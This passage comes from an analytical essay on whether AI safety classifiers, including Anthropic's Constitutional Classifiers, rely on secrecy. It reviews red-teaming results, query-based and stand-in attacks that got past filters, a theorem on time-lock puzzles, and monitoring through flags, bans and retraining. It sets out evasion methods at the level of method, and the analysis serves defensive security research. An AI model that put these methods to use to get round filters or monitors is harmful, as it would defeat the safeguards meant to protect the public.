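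The difference between extraction and evasion matters for the fourth premise. If an attacker had to extract the filter's secret to defeat it, the fact that each reply reveals at most one bit would be a serious obstacle. If evading the filter is enough, a few bits may be enough too, and some attackers may not need any.

### What one accepted request is worth

A single forbidden answer is of limited use to someone trying to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, argue that a person without training would need detailed help with most steps of a long process and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. They therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, strategies that each get past a model's safeguards on most forbidden questions in a field.

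For Fable 5, Anthropic also distinguishes jailbreaks by how far they reach. Its cybersecurity filter blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the content Anthropic wants to block. A minor jailbreak unlocks only content in that margin. Anthropic classes the bypass that led to the June 2026 export controls as minor. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same demonstration on eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it.

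The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. People often disagree about whether a jailbreak is real or harmless, so any count of successful attacks depends on which ones the person counting treats as real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak within days of the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real one.

Evading a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks of kinds that had worked against the 2025 filters. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. With four choices per question, guessing would score 25%. The difference between the attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy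 less.

### How the filters have held up

Anthropic tests its filters by red teaming, or inviting people to attack them. For the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000. They estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it, though possibly as few as 3,242. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because an error in the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions, so it was stricter than a commercial product could be.

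The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) that Constitutional Classifiers had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red teaming with only one fully successful attack.

Cunningham and colleagues then ran red-teaming programmes on four versions of the system, this time with eight questions. They call an attack high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

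| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attempts per high-risk attack | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two stages, both language models | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Final system, with an activation-reading first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

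Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The trend in the table is encouraging, but the counts are small. Suppose the final system were no stronger than the two-stage version before it. In 198,000 attempts, testers would then expect about 1.74 high-risk attacks, and the probability of finding one or none would be

*e*^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48.

A system with no improvement would produce a result this good about half the time. Even a system as weak as the first version would do so about 12% of the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, which is only roughly true when people build on their earlier tries. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series.

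The two-stage version has a zero in the last column because nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero therefore reflects what the bounty participants could do in the time they had, and the same may be true of the zero for the final system.

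These results also do not show that secrecy helped. Testers of the final system could read Anthropic's 2025 paper on the design, and nobody ran the same programme with testers who also had the weights.

### Results from later in 2026

The cost of defeating a filter varies widely between companies. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated how much someone using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cybersecurity alone. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts it at $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal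 jailbreak for either this way would cost more than $14,000.

Secrecy probably doesn't explain this gap. Anthropic has published its filters' design, and its model was one of the two that held up. According to FAR.AI, the defences the weaker models lacked are publicly described and already used by other companies. Four models are too few to show that openness makes filters stronger, but the result fits the view that their strength comes mostly from the work put into them. FAR.AI warns that it withheld some attacks and that its prices are based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, involving an expert produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

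Outside testers also attacked the cybersecurity filters of Claude Fable 5.1 before its release in September. Anthropic reports that one firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. A second firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, built an automated attacker that obtained useful information on two of 200 harmful or borderline questions, and both were borderline. Anthropic still says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. The tests were also short, given that in the earlier programme on weapons questions, the one universal jailbreak for the filter that reads request and answer together took 100 hours to find.

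Developers can search for jailbreaks for longer than most outsiders can. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. An attacker must also get past the model's own refusals, which OpenAI has since worked on. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI Security Institute has the strongest record among attackers. It says it has jailbroken every model it has tested, though some now take much more time and expertise. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) describes similar findings from the institute's December 2025 report on AI trends. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest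 ChatGPT. The best filters therefore stop most people who attack them, but they have not reliably stopped well-equipped professionals.

### Evasion without the secret

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that automated probing had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, at a cost of about $330, and for the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5, at a cost of about $210. The only feedback used in the probing was whether the filter had flagged each input.

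The attack sent about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system, and each reply yielded at most one bit, for a total of at most 660,000 bits about the filter. In the earlier example of a simple activation-reading classifier, the weights alone took up about three million bits, and a filter made from a language model has many more. The attack cannot have recovered a set of weights that size. A rough imitation of the filter might take fewer bits, but the attack did not require one.

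Such limited feedback hardly helps an attacker who must guess a random offset all at once, because all wrong guesses look the same. A classifier, by contrast, tends to judge similar texts similarly, so its decision about one text is evidence about others. Random guessing still failed in the institute's tests, even against basic classifiers, so the attack depended on using earlier replies to choose each query.

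The low price is somewhat misleading because it covers only running the attack. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans. The jailbreaks were effective, however. On a rubric for specific technical details, GPT-5's answers scored 75.6% on average. Answers from Anthropic's system scored 25.5%, or 68% after the researchers added basic prompting. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

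This supports a modified form of the fourth premise. An attacker with enough skill and enough unhindered queries could defeat a filter using only its ordinary replies, because the attacker did not need the filter's secret.

An attacker can succeed with even less access. McKenzie and colleagues prepared their attack on a stand-in filter, and it still succeeded 33% of the time. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* notes that the test filters were allowed to refuse up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in a commercial product, so they had an advantage in that respect. If attacks carry over because filters share some of their mistakes, a company that keeps its own weights completely secret is still vulnerable to attacks prepared on another filter. The researchers advise companies not to build their filters from publicly available models, since these would make unusually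 good stand-ins.

Some attackers do not need the filter to make a mistake. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's review found that ten involved only separate requests that its policy allows. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, in each case after a less capable model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. Like the reuse of hidden pointers, this method relies on things the defence has to permit. Keeping the weights more secret would not have prevented it, nor would a more accurate classifier that judges one request at a time under the same policy.

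### When attackers copy the filter

Extraction has worked against a filter that displayed its scores. Proofpoint's email filter used to include them in the headers of the messages it processed. Security researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the classifier on them and used the copy to learn how to write emails that the real filter would rate as safe. The public register of software flaws lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634.

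A copy is mainly useful for practice. The attacker can test any number of messages on it without the owner of the real filter seeing them. A stand-in offers part of the same benefit and requires no queries to the target, so extraction is worthwhile only if the copy resembles the target more closely than a stand-in would. Anthropic's chatbot filters are harder to copy than Proofpoint's because their replies contain no score. That is a good reason to keep scores hidden, but the institute's attack succeeded without them.

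### A proof that fast filters can fail

In December 2025, Quanta Magazine wrote in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* that a filter with less computing power than the model it protects will always be vulnerable. The underlying mathematical result, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), is narrower.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, messages that someone can seal quickly but that take a set amount of computing to open. In the best-known kind, opening the puzzle means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number *N*. Each squaring uses the previous result, so adding more computers does not help. The sender has a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers whose product is *N*.

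As an invented example, suppose a filter can use a million steps on each request and the model can use a billion. If a message is locked in a puzzle that takes ten million steps to solve, the model can read it but the filter cannot. Ball and colleagues show that a puzzle can also be hidden so that a fast filter cannot detect it.

Let *G* be a source of harmless prompts. The theorem states that for every sufficiently varied *G* there exist a source of harmful prompts *G*′ and a model *M*′ such that, for every filter *F* that runs much faster than *M*′,

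Pr(*F* accepts a prompt from *G*′) ≈ Pr(*F* accepts a prompt from *G*).

A usable filter has to accept nearly all harmless prompts. If it accepts 99.9% of those from *G*, it also accepts about 99.9% of the harmful ones from *G*′.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. This is realistic, since Sharma and colleagues' filters added only 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Most importantly, the theorem relies on a model, *M*′, that Ball and colleagues construct for the proof and acknowledge may behave in a contrived way. They prove that a fast prompt filter cannot protect some models, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them, so Quanta's "always" overstates the theorem.

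Ball and colleagues defend the wider message by noting that artificial-looking weaknesses have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people considered a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment inspired by the theorem, in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used a far simpler kind of puzzle to get forbidden information past the filters on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The result is evidence about those filters at the time and does not extend the proof to all models.

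The theorem holds whether the filter is secret or public, so hiding the filter would not protect a company. The same *G*′ works against every fast filter, and the attacker does not have to know which one the company uses or see any of its replies. The company could escape the result only by changing one of the theorem's conditions, for example by giving the filter more computing power or access to the inside of the model.

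A second theorem in the paper covers attackers who share a secret key with the model. Under a weaker cryptographic assumption, it shows that no practical filter can recognize their harmful prompts, even a filter slower than the model. These attackers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, because the company cannot pick out their prompts without the key even if it knows their whole method. The theorem requires the model to cooperate with the attacker, which Ball and colleagues admit may be uncommon today.

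The first theorem also assumes that a filter examines only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's current filters examine the answer too. Plain instructions for making a weapon look dangerous however well the user disguised the request. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for output filters, but it applies to cases where harm is hard to judge. They note that building an output filter is trivial where harm is easy to recognize. The first stage of Anthropic's system also uses the main model's activations. If the model has to solve a puzzle before it can follow the message inside, traces of that message may appear in those activations. Using the activations puts the filter outside the theorem's conditions, but does not prove that the filter would catch the message.

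### Publishing everything

If an operating system published the random offset of every program it started, attackers could look up any address they needed, and layout randomization would protect nothing. A filter would still make the same decision about every text if Anthropic published everything about it, including its policy, training data, weights and threshold. It would therefore continue to block anyone who simply typed in a dangerous question that it classified correctly.

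People trying to evade the filter would gain a great deal from having a copy of it. They could run it on their own computers and see exact scores instead of only whether it had flagged something. They could also run a search on the scale of the institute's 660,000 queries without leaving a record with Anthropic. However, the weights of the first stage, which reads the main model's activations, would be of little use without that model.

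After Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it published a detailed list of the harms that the model's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. Fable 5.1's filters cover much the same content, and its outside testers still reported no universal jailbreak. But outsiders can guess a filter's forbidden topics more easily than its other parts, so this is little evidence of what would happen if the weights became public.

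To estimate the loss, let *a* be the share of attacks that succeed without inside knowledge and *b* the share that succeed with it. The filter stops 1 − *a* of attacks while its secrets are safe and 1 − *b* after they are published. The part of its protection that depends on secrecy is therefore

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

For a random offset, this share is 100%, because once the offset leaks, randomization no longer stops any of the attacks it stopped before. For MELON, the defence against prompt injection that Nasr and colleagues attacked, *a* was 76% and *b* was 95%, so secrecy accounts for 19 of the 24 percentage points of protection, or 79%. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, the success rates were 33% and 71%, so secrecy accounts for 38 of the 67 points, or 57%, if the attack prepared on a stand-in counts as the uninformed one. That comparison is less exact, because even the better-placed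 attackers did not have full knowledge of the filters and might have succeeded more than 71% of the time if they had.

These two defences, then, lost more than half of their protection against determined attackers when those attackers were better informed. A published filter still works, unlike a published random offset, but mainly against people who make no special effort to evade it. The two defences were fairly weak to begin with, and the proportion of protection lost could be quite different for a filter like Anthropic's.

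Most published tests of the strongest filters estimate *a*. Bounty participants and the AI Security Institute worked from the filter's replies. Even in Anthropic's internal tests of Fable 5.1, the automated attacker learns roughly what an outside user could. It gets 400 calls to the model and finds out when the filter has blocked it. To measure *b*, a company would have to give skilled attackers the weights as well and set them the same questions.

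## Detecting probes and replacing a leaked secret

The AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's filter took about 660,000 queries, and nobody stopped it. The argument's fifth premise is that defenders cannot detect such probing or replace the secret in time.

### Crash detectors

A wrong guess at a memory address usually crashes a process, so the developers of PaX suggested combining randomization with a program that watches for crashes and reacts to them. Shacham and colleagues call this program a watcher and doubt that it has any good way to react.

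If the watcher alerts an administrator, the alert probably comes too late. The attack in "On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" took 216 seconds on average, less time than a person needs to study the traffic and decide what to do. If the watcher shuts the server down, it stops the break-in, but anyone who can crash the server can then keep it offline with little effort. Reports from 2000 put Amazon's downtime losses at about $180,000 an hour. If the server stays up while engineers look for a fix, the attacker can carry on.

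A company might prefer a server that is down to one that an attacker controls. But a crash doesn't show whether an attacker could take control, because many flaws only let outsiders crash a program. Even Apache's developers believed for several days that a certain flaw could do no more than crash their server on 32-bit machines, and they revised their analysis after somebody released a working attack.

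A watcher could instead tolerate occasional crashes. Shacham and colleagues point out that if it acts after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can safely make nine guesses a minute. At that rate, finding a 16-bit offset takes about two and a half days on average, which a patient attacker could accept. Finding the 28-bit offset of 64-bit Linux would take about 28 years. But if the attacker can test one byte at a time, as Bittau and colleagues did, the attack needs only about 640 requests and takes little more than an hour.

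The watcher could also block the attacker's network address while the server keeps serving everyone else. This works only if the requests that cause the crashes come from a few addresses. Attackers in 2004 already controlled networks of hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers, so no single machine had to connect to the target more than once. Large sites also spread requests over many servers, and a watcher on one server would miss the crashes on the others.

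None of this helps against a leak that causes no crash. An attacker who reads an address through a disclosure flaw makes no wrong guesses, and even the search for code-pointer integrity's hidden region could avoid crashes. *Securing Software Systems by Preventing Information Leaks* (Lu, 2017) describes a detector called Buddy, which runs two copies of a program with different memory layouts and gives both the same input. Their output should be identical, but an address would differ between them, so Buddy can detect when the program is about to send one out. On a machine that was already almost fully loaded, Buddy slowed standard test programs by 8.3% on average. It compares only what the copies send, so it would miss a secret leaked through timing.

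### Flags, accounts and bans

The owner of a filter starts with much better information about probes than a defender who relies on address-space randomization. Each failed attempt to get past the filter gives the owner a flag, the text of the request and the account that sent it. The owner can also ban one account and keep the service running for everyone else, so they don't have to choose between going offline and staying exposed.

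The AI Security Institute concluded from its attack that better filters alone may not be enough if they check each exchange separately. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries or accounts. The simplest version counts flags. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, and an honest user sends 1,000 requests in a month. That user can expect one flag, and if the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If the filter flags half of an attacker's requests, the attacker would reach ten flags after about 20 requests.

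UK AISI's own tests would have failed such a check. The institute wrote in its paper that the attack draws many flags while it searches. It ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans, and said that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. The tests therefore don't show that an ordinary user could have collected enough replies to defeat the filters.

Researchers used to rate attacks of this kind by their total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the attacker mainly pays for the flagged ones. They write the cost of an attack as

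cost = *Q*(total) × *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged),

where *Q* counts queries, *c*₀ is the small cost of sending any query, and *c*(flagged) is the much larger cost of a flag, which can lead to the loss of an account. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

They examined six standard attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker alters a picture slightly until the classifier accepts it. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. They then redesigned several attacks to draw fewer flags, though this took more queries overall. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the standard attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the redesigned one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. On a site that restricts an account after seven violations, as Facebook does,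 the standard attack would need 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. Other redesigned attacks sent at least 350 times as many queries as the originals, which is worthwhile only if flags hinder the attacker far more than extra queries do.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much bans would add to the cost of the institute's attack. If half of its 660,000 queries were flagged and each account lasted for seven flags, the attacker would need about 47,000 accounts. Even at a dollar each, they would cost over 140 times the $330 the institute spent on the attack. The true number could be much lower or higher, because the flag rate comes from attacks on images and the number of flags per account comes from Facebook.

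Some attackers can obtain accounts on nearly that scale. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*, reports Anthropic's allegation that the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account. Copying a model's abilities can be done largely with harmless-looking requests, so these accounts probably drew fewer flags than a search for a jailbreak would. Anthropic linked the accounts partly through their network addresses and metadata, so using many accounts does not guarantee that an attack stays hidden.

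### How many accounts developers ban

Anthropic bans far more accounts than it did a year ago. Its Transparency Hub, which publishes figures on policy enforcement, reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026). These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its products. Anthropic can ban accounts in very large numbers, but the totals do not show how many of those accounts were probing its filters or how long they had been doing it.

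Some of the bans were mistakes. Of 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded, up from about 3% in the previous six months. Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate, because they came from only about 3.5% of the banned accounts. Some honest users may have given up, while people running fraudulent accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal.

Counting flags could make such mistakes common among certain groups of users. The calculation above assumed that false alarms affect users at random, but in practice they affect people who work on subjects close to the forbidden ones. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could have collected ten flags in a morning. A wide safety margin therefore makes each flag weaker evidence that the user means harm. A developer with such a filter would need other evidence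 before banning anyone, such as hundreds of small variations on the same request.

Developers can also make new accounts harder to get. In April 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun asking some users for a passport or other government ID and a live selfie. A spokesperson said this applied to a small number of cases in which activity suggested fraud or abuse. Identity checks could make it far more expensive to run thousands of accounts. However, wrongly suspected users must hand over identity documents to keep using the product. Batch-level monitoring reduces privacy even for users who are never suspected, because the developer has to keep records of what people asked and compare them across conversations.

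### Attacks that draw no flags

Because the filter doesn't flag requests that evade it, flags can expose the search for a jailbreak but not its later use. The attacker may also search on a stand-in for the real target. Debenedetti and colleagues call attacks prepared this way "perfectly stealthy" because they send no flagged queries to the real target, but add that these attacks succeed less often. Training the stand-in on the real filter's decisions might make it a better match, but the attacker would then need examples of requests that the filter blocks, and each of those would be flagged.

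To catch these attacks, the developer has to look at what the filter accepted. Anthropic says that some of Fable 5's defences analyse patterns of misuse after the event. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested an automatic method called active monitoring. It separates the suspected jailbreak wording from the rest of the request and adds it to several questions known to be harmful. If the model answers them, the wording is probably a jailbreak.

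Active monitoring missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts. A regularly retrained classifier missed only 0.2% at the same false-positive rate. But active monitoring needs no training examples, and it found some new kinds of attack that the classifier missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts. On a service with a million prompts a day, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms daily, so the analysts would need some way to narrow them down.

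### Changing the layout

An operating system can replace a random offset almost at once, so it might seem that frequent changes would make guessing hopeless. Shacham and colleagues showed that they hardly help. While an *n*-bit offset stays the same, every wrong guess eliminates one possibility, and the attacker needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ tries on average. If the system draws a new offset after every guess, nothing is eliminated, and each try succeeds with probability *p* = 1/2ⁿ. Let *E* be the average number of tries. The attacker always makes the first one, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and leaves them exactly where they started, so

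*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p* = 2ⁿ.

Changing the layout between guesses therefore doubles the average number of tries from 2ⁿ⁻¹ to 2ⁿ, the same increase as adding one random bit to the offset. For PaX, the average rises from 32,768 to 65,536. Changing the layout several times between guesses doesn't help further, because the next guess is just as likely to be right. A changing layout also removes the attacker's certainty of succeeding within 2ⁿ tries, leaving a 37% chance that all of them fail.

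The one-bit result applies to attackers who must guess the whole offset at once. Giving each new process its own layout hinders Bittau and colleagues' byte-by-byte attack far more, because the attacker must then guess all 28 bits together, which takes about 268 million tries on average instead of 640.

Lu built RuntimeASLR, a system that moves the memory of a web server's child processes to new random positions when the parent creates them. Each child inherits pointers that would be wrong after the move, so RuntimeASLR tracks every pointer in the parent and corrects the child's copies. The tracking slows only the parent, so the children that answer requests run at full speed. In Lu's test, Bittau and colleagues' technique worked against ordinary nginx but failed against nginx with RuntimeASLR.

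Changing the layout can also make leaked addresses out of date. Shacham and colleagues expected this benefit in 2004, although they thought it infeasible to rearrange a C program while it was running. Researchers have since built several systems that do this. In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (2019), Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues measured how often the layout has to change to stop a page-by-page code search like the one by Snow and colleagues.

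In timed searches of programs including nginx and Firefox, the longest safe interval between layout changes ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the program. If the layout changes more often than that, the pages the attacker has already read go out of date before the search is complete. The address that leaked first affected how long the search took, but not what the attacker eventually found. Changing the layout every few milliseconds slows the program down.

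A layout that changes slightly too slowly still stops some attacks. Suppose an attack takes *t* seconds, starts at a random moment and has to finish before the next change. If the layout changes every *T* seconds and *T* is longer than *t*, the chance that the attack finishes in time is

1 − *t*/*T*.

An attack that takes 1.5 seconds succeeds 85% of the time if the layout changes every ten seconds, 25% of the time if it changes every two, and never if it changes every second. But changing the layout doesn't fix the flaw that leaked the first address, so an attacker who runs out of time can try again. Ahmed and colleagues' intervals apply only to attackers who have to search for code. When an entire library moves as a block, an attacker can locate it with one subtraction and act almost as soon as the address leaks.

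### Retraining a filter

No developer can retrain a filter every few seconds. A routine revision of Fable 5's biology filter took several weeks. The response to a bypass found by Amazon's researchers better shows how fast a developer can move in an emergency. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, and by 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and a US government testing centre had examined the classifier. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

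Nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 during most of those 18 days, because Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone. The order barred foreign nationals, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Still, the suspension stopped both the attack and the service, as a crash detector does when it shuts down a server. Anthropic now says that for the most severe jailbreaks it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

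The new classifier's success rate of over 99% covers only the technique in Amazon's report. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used older models to test whether a retrained filter also stops modified versions of an attack. They took one successful example of each of six types of attack, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations per type, and retrained a filter on the results. Attacks of the same types then succeeded 99.6% less often, and modified versions, such as the same trick with a different code or disguise, 93.6% less often. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

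Retraining thus removes most of the old filter's known mistakes and many similar ones. This is probably more than a new random seed would remove, because the developer trains the filter on the attacks that succeeded. But Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer would notice attacks after they succeeded. They also wrote the modified versions themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it got past the new filter.

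Filters need regular retraining even if nobody leaks anything about them, because the attacks in circulation change. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining cut the misses from 4% to 0.3% at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000. After the first month, retraining needed no human labels because the detector labelled each week's new examples itself. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, but it failed on completely new kinds. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform against someone deliberately probing it.

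A new version also leaves the attacker's method intact. The AI Security Institute describes its attack as a general procedure rather than a one-off trick that developers can patch. Retraining the filter may block the jailbreak that the procedure found, but the attacker can run the procedure again on the new version, just as someone exploiting a disclosure flaw can read a new address after the layout changes. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore aimed their countermeasures at the procedure itself.

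### Which defender is better placed

The owner of a filter usually sees more of an attack than the owner of a randomized program, but takes far longer to change the secret. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time the institute's testers needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. By the formula used above for changing layouts, a seven-hour attack would have about a 98% chance of fitting between two filter versions released 18 days apart, and about a 96% chance if the filter were retrained weekly. A filter's owner therefore cannot retrain often enough to stop a skilled attacker, and has to make the search itself slower.

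Bans work better when the filter also changes regularly. If a search needs 330,000 flags and each account can trigger seven before it is banned, an attacker who has to finish within 18 days must open about 2,600 accounts a day. If the filter changes every week, the attacker must open about 6,700 a day. These figures assume that the attacker has to start again with each version. If the new filter shares many of the old one's mistakes, some of the earlier work carries over and the attacker needs fewer accounts.

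The fifth premise is therefore too pessimistic about long searches on ordinary accounts, which raise so many flags that a developer who monitors them has a good chance of stepping in. It is much more accurate for attackers who prepare on a stand-in, or who already have a working jailbreak and use it sparingly. These attackers raise few flags or none, and may get what they want weeks before the developer releases a new version of the filter.

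## Who should know how a filter works

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should prepare for the details of its filter to leak, but the principle doesn't determine how much the developer should publish.

### Reasons to publish

Hall and colleagues recommend that AI developers borrow the threat model from security engineering, a statement of what a system guarantees, against which threats and under what conditions, and of what it does not guarantee. They think AI research has given too little attention to what systems do not guarantee. Ideally, anyone who thought of a new threat could read the statement and tell whether the system was meant to stop it.

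A developer might state in a safety filter's threat model that the filter is meant to stop an untrained person who sends a few hundred requests, but not a well-funded team with thousands of accounts. Customers and regulators could plan for this limit, and attackers would learn little they couldn't find out by trying. Anthropic already provides part of this information in its list of the harms its cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

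Openness also lets outsiders look for mistakes. Hiding a system leaves its flaws in place and may only delay the people who would have reported them. Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymization, the removal of identifying details from data. Organizations used to publish "anonymized" records quite freely, despite some early warnings. They took the risk more seriously after researchers identified people in data from AOL and Netflix.

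Some information that would help attackers would also help these outsiders. François and colleagues point out that some standard measures of a filter's accuracy require its probability scores, so nobody outside the company can calculate those measures for a service that returns only a verdict. Hiding the scores slows down someone searching for a jailbreak, but it also keeps researchers from comparing filters properly.

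Hall and colleagues' remaining argument is about public trust. Most people cannot judge an AI system for themselves, and often they can't avoid it because an employer or a government agency chose it. Most people can't judge bridges or medicines for themselves either, so they rely on testing and certification by others. Hall and colleagues see transparency as a way to build similar mechanisms for AI.

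These arguments are about AI transparency in general. Hall and colleagues say they are not writing about the security of AI systems, and that their principles do not require developers to disclose every detail. They offer no evidence that a filter with public weights would stop more attacks than a secret one, and they acknowledge that people can game a guardrail once they know what it measures.

### A proof that closed systems attract the wrong people

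Sunoo Park, one of Hall's co-authors, has since tried to put the security community's view on a firmer footing. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity*, model hackers who choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report what they find and bad ones exploit it. If *n* hackers examine the same system, the probability that hacker *i* finds a flaw first is

*w*(*s*ᵢ) / (*w*(*s*₁) + … + *w*(*s*ₙ)),

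where *s* is a hacker's skill and *w* is a weight that increases with skill. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one has a cost. Bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to pay it.

Suppose that working out how a closed system functions takes $10,000 worth of effort. A researcher who expects a $5,000 reward will look elsewhere, but a criminal who expects to make $50,000 will go ahead. In this case, secrecy deters only the person who would have reported the flaw.

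Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, good hackers are more likely to find a flaw first in an open system than in a closed one, and bad hackers are less likely to. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning any situation where no hacker could do better by changing plans. The number of hackers doesn't have to be very large. If many hackers each have a small chance of examining a system, and five do so on average, the probability that nobody does is about *e*⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

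The proof assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and it does not immediately extend to cases where examining them has a small cost for everyone. For filters, a bigger problem is the assumption that reported flaws get fixed. If a filter has thousands of similar weaknesses and the developer can repair only some of them, it matters less who finds the first one.

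The model also defines "open" broadly, to include publishing documentation, promising not to sue researchers, and paying them for reports. A developer could do the last two and keep its weights private. It could even make research easier for trusted researchers alone, which the model does not cover, since its open systems are equally open to criminals.

### Reasons to withhold

FAR.AI, whose staff showed that attacks prepared on a stand-in filter can work on another system, advises developers to make good stand-ins hard to obtain. It recommends that they keep their filters, and closely related ones, out of open-weight releases and out of moderation services, which let programmers submit a text and get back a verdict. It also suggests training filters on private data, so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

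A moderation service built on the same classifier as a chatbot's filter would be especially useful to attackers. Moderation services exist to receive harmful text, so a long run of flagged submissions would look like normal use. An attacker who sent the same submissions to the chatbot could lose their account.

Following this advice hurts small companies that build on open models and need published filters such as gpt-oss-safeguard. If the leading companies shared nothing resembling their own filters, these developers would have to use weaker ones. A company can reduce this harm by publishing a filter that differs substantially from the one it uses.

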